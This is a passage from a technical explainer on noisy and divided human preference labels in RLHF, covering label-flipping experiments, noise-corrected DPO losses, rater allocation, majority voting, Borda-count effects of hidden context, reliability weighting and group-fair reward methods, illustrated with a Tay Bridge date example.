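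A model that could learn only one general rule about dates would settle at a gap of 1.10, where the effects of the correct and incorrect labels balance. A large network can also memorise details of the mislabelled pairs, which lowers its loss on those pairs but makes its scores for new answers worse.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tracked the loss on individual pairs during training. The loss was soon low for most pairs, but it stayed high or fluctuated for some. The researchers then trained one reward model on the full dataset and another on a low-loss subset half its size, and used each to train a policy. On helpfulness prompts, the policy from the subset won 40.7% of comparisons with reference answers and lost 21.6%. The policy from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%, so the extra pairs seem to have done more harm than good. A high loss doesn't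 prove that a label is wrong, though, because an unusual but correct label can also contradict the model.

Strong optimisation makes the remaining errors more harmful. If the rewards of 20 equally good answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by 0.56 on average. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 0.97. If the Tay Bridge answer with the wrong year gains 0.3 from random error, ideal RLHF training with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. Halving the random errors takes about four times as many labels.

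### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the harm from labelling error by reversing a known share of labels before training. Wang and colleagues did this with two small models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on the TL;DR summarization dataset. GPT-5 then compared each DPO-trained policy with the same model before preference training. The table shows how often the DPO policy won.

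| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

The original labels already contained some noise. If 20% of them were randomly wrong, reversing a random 40% of all the labels would bring the noise rate to 44%, and the developer would need about 69 times as many labels as with clean data. Even so, DPO won more than half the time.

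The researchers also trained reward models on the flipped labels and used them to pick the best of 20 answers. With 20% of labels flipped, the win rate fell less than with DPO in three of the four combinations. But with 40% flipped, Qwen's reward model on HH-RLHF won only 43.9% of the time, so its choices were worse than the model's default answers.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. They compared DPO on data with some labels flipped against DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no damage. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The judge was a reward model from the Skywork project, for which Liu and colleagues curated preference pairs.

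These win rates measure which answers a judge prefers, and no one in either study counted factual errors. They are also an unreliable measure of how well a model has learned the preferences in its training data. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured both win rate and accuracy at identifying the preferred answer for a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. On the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy from 68% to 52%, close to chance, but the win rate fell only from 67% to 64%. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% left accuracy at 93.5% but cut the win rate from 87% to 34%. A developer who wants to know whether noisy labels cause factual errors would have to check the facts in the answers.

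### Correcting the loss

Several methods change the loss to account for flipped labels. In the formulas below, Δ is the reward of the answer labelled better minus the reward of the other answer.

**Label smoothing** treats every label as if it were only probably right:

−(1 − η) log σ(Δ) − η log σ(−Δ).

This discourages extreme gaps, but it shrinks the preference a second time rather than recovering the true one. In the example above, labelling error had already reduced 90% to 70%, and smoothing with η = 0.25 reduces it to 60%.

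**A loss with a known noise rate** subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

[−(1 − η) log σ(Δ) + η log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on clean labels, but it can be erratic on individual pairs. At a noise rate of 45%, the two terms have weights of 5.5 and −4.5, so a few pairs can have a very large effect. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes this instability in an earlier loss of the same kind.

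**Wang and colleagues' loss** builds the flips into the predicted probability of each label:

−log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η).

The methods differ most on pairs where the model strongly contradicts the label. For η = 0.25, the pull towards the labelled answer is:

| Loss | Model contradicts label (Δ = −3) | Model is undecided (Δ = 0) | Model agrees with label (Δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
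| Standard | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Known noise rate | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues' loss nearly ignores labels to which the model assigns a very low probability, so the model learns mostly from pairs where that probability is close to ½. Luo and colleagues' method goes further by giving each pair its own reliability weight. A pair with a weight of 1 counts as usual, a pair with a weight of ½ has no effect, and a pair with a weight of 0 counts as if its label were reversed. The method starts with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of the labels that the resulting model rates least probable.

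The table below shows win rates at the highest flip rate in each experiment. The HH-RLHF and TL;DR columns show Llama-3.2-3B's win rates against the model before preference training, and the UltraFeedback column shows win rates against a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels.

| Method | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.8% | 56.1% | 34.5% |
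| Label smoothing | 70.9% | 57.0% | 29.9% |
| Known noise rate | 84.4% | 77.3% | 40.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.6% | 77.2% | not tested |
| Reliability weights | not tested | not tested | 55.1% |

The best methods in Luo and colleagues' results may help mainly by keeping the model from fitting any single label too closely, rather than by finding the flipped labels. The group's own system lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. A rival method, PLC-DPO, spread its corrections over flipped and unflipped pairs as if at random, but its average win rate was almost the same (54.0% against 54.1%). Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped.

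There is also a limit to how reliably anyone can detect a flipped label. Luo and colleagues prove that even if you know the true preference exactly, and a flip is as likely as not, the best guess about whether a label has flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true reward gap. For a 90% preference, the error rate is 10%. Identifying every flip in a dataset of 20,000 pairs would require gaps of around 10, equivalent to preferences of 99.995%.

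### Guessing the noise rate, or letting it vary

Developers rarely know η. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still reaches the right solution if the assumed η is higher than the true one. They recommend setting it high enough to cover the likely noise. The proof assumes that careful raters would always prefer the same answer. In that case the ideal gap is infinite, so overcorrecting can't make it too large.

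Overcorrecting for labelling error exaggerates the majority's preference when careful raters disagree. If 80% of careful raters prefer A and nobody mislabels, but the developer assumes an error rate of η = 0.25, the formula can't produce an observed preference above 75%. The developer will therefore fit a preference of 100%, as if every careful rater preferred A.

The probability that a label is flipped may also vary from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is to the model, and the size of the reward gap. They alternate between updating these estimates and training the policy. If the estimated probability exceeds one half, training favours the answer that was labelled as worse. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, their method identified the preferred answer 71% of the time, compared with 52% for DPO.

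The test favoured the method because the researchers generated the flips with a formula based on the same kinds of features. They reversed a label whenever its estimated flip probability passed 0.8. Although they gave the correction only the length features, the flips followed a pattern it could learn. Errors that raters make because they don't know a date might not follow such a pattern. The features also stay the same if the two answers swap places, so they can show that long answers are hard to judge but not that raters favour the longer one.

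### One label on many pairs, or several on fewer?

Developers can also reduce noise by having more raters label each item, but with a fixed number of judgements this can leave them with less information overall. With 12,000 judgements, they could label 12,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs three times. At a noise rate of η = 0.25, a majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a single rater. But a label with noise rate η is equivalent to about (1 − 2η)² of a clean one, so the 12,000 single labels are equivalent to about 3,000 clean labels and the 4,000 majority labels to only about 1,890.

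By this measure, labelling each pair once beats taking the majority of three labels at every noise rate below one half. The calculation assumes that flips are independent, that the model can combine what it learns from different pairs, and that extra pairs cost nothing to prepare. If preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a judgement, three labels per pair become more cost-effective at η = 0.25. They may also be safer when a network tends to memorise individual mistakes.

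Khetan and colleagues similarly concluded that, for image classification, it is best to label as many images as possible once each when unlabelled images cost almost nothing and raters are good enough. Their method estimates each rater's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, so every rater has to label a fair number of images, which is an argument against a very large pool. Forty people sharing 12,000 judgements would provide 300 each, but 4,000 people would provide only three each, too few to tell who is careless.

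Google Research's case for using more raters per item concerns evaluation, where the aim is to tell which of two models is better. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), simulated one model whose answers matched the raters' distribution and another that was noisier, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart reliably.

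| Ratings simulated | Best raters per item for matching the majority label | Best raters per item for matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 1 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 100 | 240 |

The recommendation of more than ten raters therefore applies mainly when an evaluation must capture the range of opinion. If the score depends only on the majority label, adding items usually helps more than adding raters per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many twice. Pandita and colleagues did not check their simulations against newly collected ratings, and they tested only one kind of noise.

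The general lesson applies to training better than the numbers do. A factual question has one right answer, so its labels resemble the majority-label case, and what a reward model learns from one pair can also help it with another. A developer who wants to predict how opinion divides, as a distributional reward model does, needs several raters on at least some pairs. But the figures of ten raters per item and about 1,000 ratings in total come from comparing two models, so we can infer little from them about how many labels it takes to train one.

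A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and have several people judge a small random sample. If raters agree on 68% of the sample, the noise rate from independent errors is at most 20%. The sample should involve many raters, because one person's habits recur across items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits increased the number of ratings needed for a statistically significant result. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of pairs. Experts who check sources can also find errors that the original raters shared.

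### When the errors are not random

Seven in ten raters prefer the Tay Bridge answer with the wrong year. If the labels contain no random errors but the developer uses Wang and colleagues' loss with an assumed noise rate of 25%, the fitted preference x has to satisfy 0.5x + 0.25 = 0.7, so x is 90%. The correction increases the wrong answer's reward lead from 0.85 to 2.20, even though no random error had reduced it.

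Measured against the truth, the noise rate on this pair is 70%, which breaks the condition that η be below one half. The average noise rate can be low even when some pairs break this condition. If 10% of labels are wrong on nine tenths of the pairs and 80% are wrong on the rest, the overall rate is 17%. Correcting every pair for 17% noise would reduce the apparent support for the right answer on the difficult tenth from 20% to under 5%.

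Methods that estimate the reliability of each label separately also have trouble, because they start from a model trained on the same labels. Luo and colleagues show that even a minority of flips can push DPO in the wrong direction if the flips depend on a feature of the answers, and that their own method then stays close to its starting point. In one set of simulations, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as confident wording is unrelated to the date of a bridge collapse. The direction DPO learned was on average 34 degrees from the true one, compared with 32 degrees with reliability weights and 9 degrees with correct labels.

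A developer can make up for random flips by collecting more labels, since even at a noise rate of 40% a million labels are as useful as about 40,000 clean ones, but has to find and correct errors that most raters share. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of their dataset, and it beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Careful curation can therefore produce a strong reward model from relatively few pairs, though the result doesn't show how many of the errors that curation dealt with were shared rather than random.

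## What happens when the raters who know better are outvoted?

More labels can make up for random errors because careful judgements still favour the better answer. Extra labels don't help when only a few raters know the subject and most of the others prefer the wrong answer. Suppose 20% of the pool know when the Tay Bridge fell and always choose the answer with the correct year. The other 80% can't tell, and 70% of them choose the confident answer with the wrong year. The wrong answer gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the votes and the correct one gets 44%.

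When 56% of comparisons favor the wrong answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, higher than the right answer's. Ideal RLHF training with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 11. Recruiting more people in the same proportions doesn't change the reward gap, and taking a majority vote among more raters per item makes the label more likely to be wrong.

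| Raters who know the date | Votes for the correct answer | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 18% | under 1% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 11% |
| 40% | 58% | 71% | 95% |

If w is the share of uninformed raters who choose the wrong answer, the correct answer wins only when informed raters make up more than 1 − 1/(2w) of the pool. That threshold is about 17% when w is 60%, 29% when w is 70%, and 44% when w is 90%.

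In this example, the majority goes wrong more because the uninformed raters lean toward the wrong answer than because they are uninformed. If they chose at random, the correct answer would get 60% of the votes, and a majority of 101 raters would be right 98% of the time. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) gives a guarantee for majority voting that, like Condorcet's theorem, requires accuracy above one half, but it applies this condition to the raters' average. The pool in this example averages 44%, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

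### What a reward model learns from a mixed pool

A reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers, but not whether the rater knew the date. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote in comparisons with the other answers.

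The proof assumes that training has minimised the loss and that the data contain every pair equally often. The share of wins the model predicts for each answer must then equal the share it actually won, ignoring a small correction that keeps rewards from growing too large. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins, so answers that won more must have higher rewards.

With two answers, the Borda count just picks the majority's choice. With three, it can reject an answer that most raters prefer to each of the others. Suppose the model can give these answers about the Tay Bridge:

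- C gives December 1879 but adds that the year may be wrong.
- W gives a detailed, confident account with the year 1878.
- X says flatly that the bridge fell in the 1890s.

This time 60% of raters know the date and rank the answers C, W, X. The other 40% dislike hedging and rank them W, X, C. C beats both rivals by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count is 60%. W gets only 40% against C but 100% against X, so its Borda count is 70%. The fitted reward model gives the wrong answer, W, the highest reward even though most raters know the date. It puts W ahead of C by about 0.31, which implies that 58% of raters prefer W to C when only 40% do.

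They could prevent this by falsely claiming to prefer X to W, which would lower W's count to 40% and make C win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting is known to create such incentives, so a developer can't assume that raters who understand the system will report their true preferences.

The Borda count can also favor an answer with a lower average benefit. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Suppose that information about a grant for poorer students benefits the 20% who qualify by 10 points each, while everyone else loses 1 point by wasting time reading it. Including the information gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so training removes it.

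Hidden differences do less harm when they add the same random spread to the value of every answer. The researchers show that the ranking then matches average benefit. Knowledge of a date instead changes the ranking of particular answers. The researchers also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters are given. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 3.7% of the time, while a model trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time. Mixing accuracy ratings with style ratings could likewise make a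 reward model less likely to prefer the accurate reply.

The theorem is exact only when the reward model can assign any reward to each answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, also notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast number of related answers and changes as developers collect more data. What the reward model learns from other pairs of answers could therefore help or hurt C.

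### How much benefit can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far preference training can fall short of the best possible average benefit to users. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted policy could give to the average benefit the trained policy gives. If distortion is 2, users may get as little as half the average benefit that was possible.

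In their model, each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. A user prefers one answer to another with probability σ(k × difference in benefit), where k measures how sharply choices follow benefits. Suppose that k = 5, that 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer P and 0 from Q, and that the other 80% get 0 from P and 0.1 from Q. The first group chooses P 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 38% of the time, so the overall vote is almost exactly even. Yet P's average benefit is 0.20 and Q's is 0.08, because the votes can't fully reflect how much more the minority has at stake.

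If there are many answers like Q, nothing in the votes singles out P. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ),

which is 2.5 at k = 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that would win at least half of its comparisons against any permitted rival, so it doesn't need to give every answer a single reward.

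RLHF does worse. If the policy can move any distance from the starting model, the distortion can exceed this limit but not its square, which is 6.4 at k = 5. If the policy has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with k when most of the comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never produces. The scores of the remaining answers then depend mainly on how they compare with the popular one, and a tiny minority's favourite can score higher than an answer that modestly benefits nearly everyone. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to usual practice.

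These results assume that people tend to choose what benefits them. A rater who picks the wrong date because it sounds confident isn't choosing what benefits them, so even the optimal method can fail on factual questions. Nash learning would choose C in the three-answer example because C beats both other answers, but it would choose the wrong year in the two-answer example because 56% of raters did.

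### Majority labels, individual ratings and unanimous pairs

A majority label discards the ratings of informed raters who are outvoted. With single ratings, the wrong answer's lead is 0.24. If a developer replaces each set of 11 ratings with a majority label, 66% of the labels favour the wrong answer and its lead grows to 0.66. With 101 ratings per label, the lead is about 2.1.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data labelling and criticise majority voting. They argue that researchers too often treat raters as "noisy sensors" whose disagreement is an error to clean away, and that this silences minorities, particularly on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) agree about subjective tasks but consider majority voting adequate for objective ones, such as labelling parts of speech.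 It is adequate there because most trained raters know the answer, but most raters may not know the answer to an equally objective question, such as the date of an event.

Keeping every rating, which reduced toxicity the most in Ali and colleagues' experiment, preserves the ratings of the 44% who chose the correct year. They are still outvoted, but by a smaller margin than if their ratings were discarded, so another signal, such as an automatic check of the date, can more easily reverse the result.

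Keeping only unanimous pairs is worse than either. If five raters judge each of many pairs like this one, all five choose the wrong answer on 5.5% of pairs and the correct one on 1.6%. About 77% of the remaining labels would be wrong, compared with 56% of the original ratings.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement among raters affects reward models for summaries. They took OpenAI's earlier summary comparisons, kept only pairs that several people had judged, and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each. The model trained on the set that matched the original range predicted raters' choices on new pairs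 most accurately, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate.

The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for two of the four qualities the experts rated. Consistency means a summary's facts match its source.

| Training pairs | Relevance | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | 0.09 | 0.29 |
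| Highest agreement | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Range of agreement | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Random sample | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The set that best predicted preferences was therefore much worse than the high-agreement set at tracking facts. Raters may agree most readily when one summary contains an obvious falsehood, so training on high-agreement pairs could be especially good for factual consistency. But Gooding and Mansoor say the random sample had a similar spread of agreement to the range set, and the random sample's correlation with consistency was 0.69. Because there was only one reward model per set, the range set's low correlation of 0.35 may be due more to the particular pairs than to their agreement levels.

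The researchers then used the reward models to train a small summariser. The range set led to the summaries that overlapped most with human-written references, but the researchers didn't count the summaries' factual errors.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

Majority voting treats every rater as equally good. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), attempts to improve on it go back at least to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. Their approach estimates the raters' reliability and the correct answers together, without an answer key. A simple version has four steps:

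1. Take the majority's choice on each item as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of items on which they match it.
3. Hold the vote again, giving each rater a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Suppose the same five people judge a large batch of pairs, including the one about the Tay Bridge. One is a historian who knows the date and is right on 95% of all items. The other four are right on 70% of ordinary items, but each has only a 30% chance of choosing the correct year for the bridge. If the method estimates these accuracies well, the historian gets a weight of 2.94 and each of the others gets 0.85. The historian then loses only when all four of the others choose the opposite answer.

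If every item in the batch is as hard as the Tay Bridge one, the provisional truth is wrong 65% of the time. The historian, who is always right, therefore appears only 35% accurate. The other four appear 75% accurate because they tend to agree with the majority they form. A score of 35% gives the historian a negative weight, so the historian's vote for an answer now counts against that answer. After two rounds, the method has almost eliminated the correct answers.

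| Rest of the batch | Chance that a majority gets the bridge right | Chance after weighting by reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly items that the others get right | 35% | 76% |
| All items as hard as the bridge | 35% | under 1% |

Reliability weighting can therefore let an informed minority prevail, but only if the crowd is right often enough on other questions to show who is reliable. Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, note that most such algorithms implicitly strengthen the majority. They instead look for an "expert core", a group whose members agree with each other unusually often. Experts tend to give the same correct answers, while people who guess at random agree only by chance.

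They tested this on six sets of multiple-choice questions about specialist subjects such as medicine, information technology and Pokémon. Selecting the expert core first made existing methods, including majority voting, perform much better. But every worker in these datasets answered every question, which gave the algorithm plenty of answers to compare. A preference dataset with one rater per pair has no overlapping answers to compare.

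The method might still work in the Tay Bridge case. Across many such pairs, two historians would always agree, while two uninformed raters would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. But the method would need at least two historians, and if the other raters all believed the same myths, they would agree just as consistently and form a larger core.

Raters who are expert in only some subjects cause another problem. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses two groups of raters, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. In that setting, the error from majority voting shrinks exponentially, while the error from the Dawid–Skene method shrinks far more slowly. A single reliability score can't show that a rater is excellent on bridges and poor on medicine. The developer could estimate a separate score for each subject,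 but would then need more ratings from each person, ideally including some on items with verified answers.

### Predicting each rater's verdict

Jury learning lets the developer decide whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then allocates the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit those descriptions, predicts their labels and combines them. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury's composition altered 14% of toxicity classifications.

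For the Tay Bridge, a developer could give all twelve seats to engineering historians, and their share of the original pool would no longer matter. But the developer would need to know which raters are engineering historians. Belay and colleagues note that the method relies on details such as raters' gender, education and politics, none of which identifies people who know about bridges.

A bigger difficulty is that the jurors are simulated. To predict how a historian would judge an answer to a new question about a date, the model needs the correct date too. Without it, the model may learn from past ratings only that historians like cautious answers with sources, and so predict that they would favour such an answer even if the year is wrong. Jury learning is better suited to predicting tastes and sensitivities, which carry over from one item to the next.

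Belay and colleagues grouped raters whose past labels agreed, which required no personal details about them. They then trained a model to predict each group's label rather than each person's. For one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, they sorted 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. They tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages, and it did better than majority labels or models of individual raters on sentiment, emotion and hate speech.

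Grouping raters could give an informed minority more weight, since a group of three counts as much as a group of five. The minority would still lose if two uninformed groups opposed it. The study also can't show whether dissenters were right, because the researchers scored the final predictions against majority labels.

### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start from the problem that a single reward model serves large groups of raters at the expense of small ones. They simulated two groups with different tastes by giving GPT-4 different instructions. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

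Their solution has two stages. First, they assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat. Then, at each step of policy training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise it. The objective is to maximise the smallest of the groups' average rewards, minus the usual KL penalty.

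The system sorted every simulated rater into the correct group after four rounds. On one dataset, its policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. But the two-group system seems to have learned from an evenly divided pool, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which gave 56.0% and 52.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so the difference between these two may be partly due to chance.

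The groups in these experiments differed in taste, and the method works differently when they differ in knowledge. Suppose the training data consist of pairs like the Tay Bridge, the system separates the informed raters from the others, and the developer centres each group's rewards on zero. Any policy that favours the correct year gives the uninformed group a negative average reward, and any policy that favours the wrong year does the same to the informed group. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the best compromise is to give each answer half the time. (A different choice of zero point would change this result.)

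Being right half the time is better than being wrong almost every time, which can happen with a single reward. But the method protects the informed group because it is worst off, not because it is right. A group of any size that believed a conspiracy theory would get the same protection, provided the system recognised it as a group. Protecting every group equally makes sense for matters of taste but can introduce errors on questions that most raters get right.

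### When is a label evidence, and when is it a vote?

The right rule depends on which of the three purposes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* a rating serves. One of these purposes is to provide evidence, which can concern either a fact or what a community thinks, so there are four cases.

| Purpose of the rating | Who should rate | A suitable question | How to combine the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
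| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, is this true?" | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Keep the proportions |
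| Public authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to say this?" | Depends on what is fair |

The paper places factual accuracy in the second row and gives the dose of a medicine as an example. It recommends separate processes for different qualities, because a single instruction can leave raters unsure of their role. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear from that wording whether they should apply their own standards, the company's or the public's. Even with separate processes, the developer still has to decide how to weigh a true answer against a pleasant one.

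Some questions involve a fact but aren't settled by it alone. The paper gives public authority the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether to decline is partly a question of legitimacy. A vote could settle that policy, but it wouldn't be evidence of who won.

For factual accuracy, the paper says that reasoning like Condorcet's may justify a single verdict, and that agreement among raters is a suitable check on quality. Both suggestions depend on raters being right more often than wrong, which they aren't on the Tay Bridge pair.

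Majority voting gives every rater's choice equal weight, but a choice is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the facts were different. An uninformed rater who picks the confident answer would pick it whichever year it contained, so that choice is no evidence of when the bridge fell, and neither are a thousand choices made the same way. The historian's choice depends on the actual year, so it is evidence even if every other rater disagrees.

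A developer can use this difference without knowing which raters are historians. Half the raters could see the original pair, and the other half a version with the years swapped, so that the confident answer gives the correct year, 1879. In the original, 44% choose the answer with the correct year. In the swapped version 76% do, made up of the informed 20% and the 56% drawn to the confident wording. Across the two versions, the correct year gets 60% of the votes. The preference for confident wording cancels out, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose the correct year.

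The developer would need a separate swap for each claim, which is practical for a single date but laborious for a two-page history. Swapping also removes only the effect of wording. If most raters had learned the wrong year at school, they would choose 1878 in both versions, and the developer would have to consult a source.
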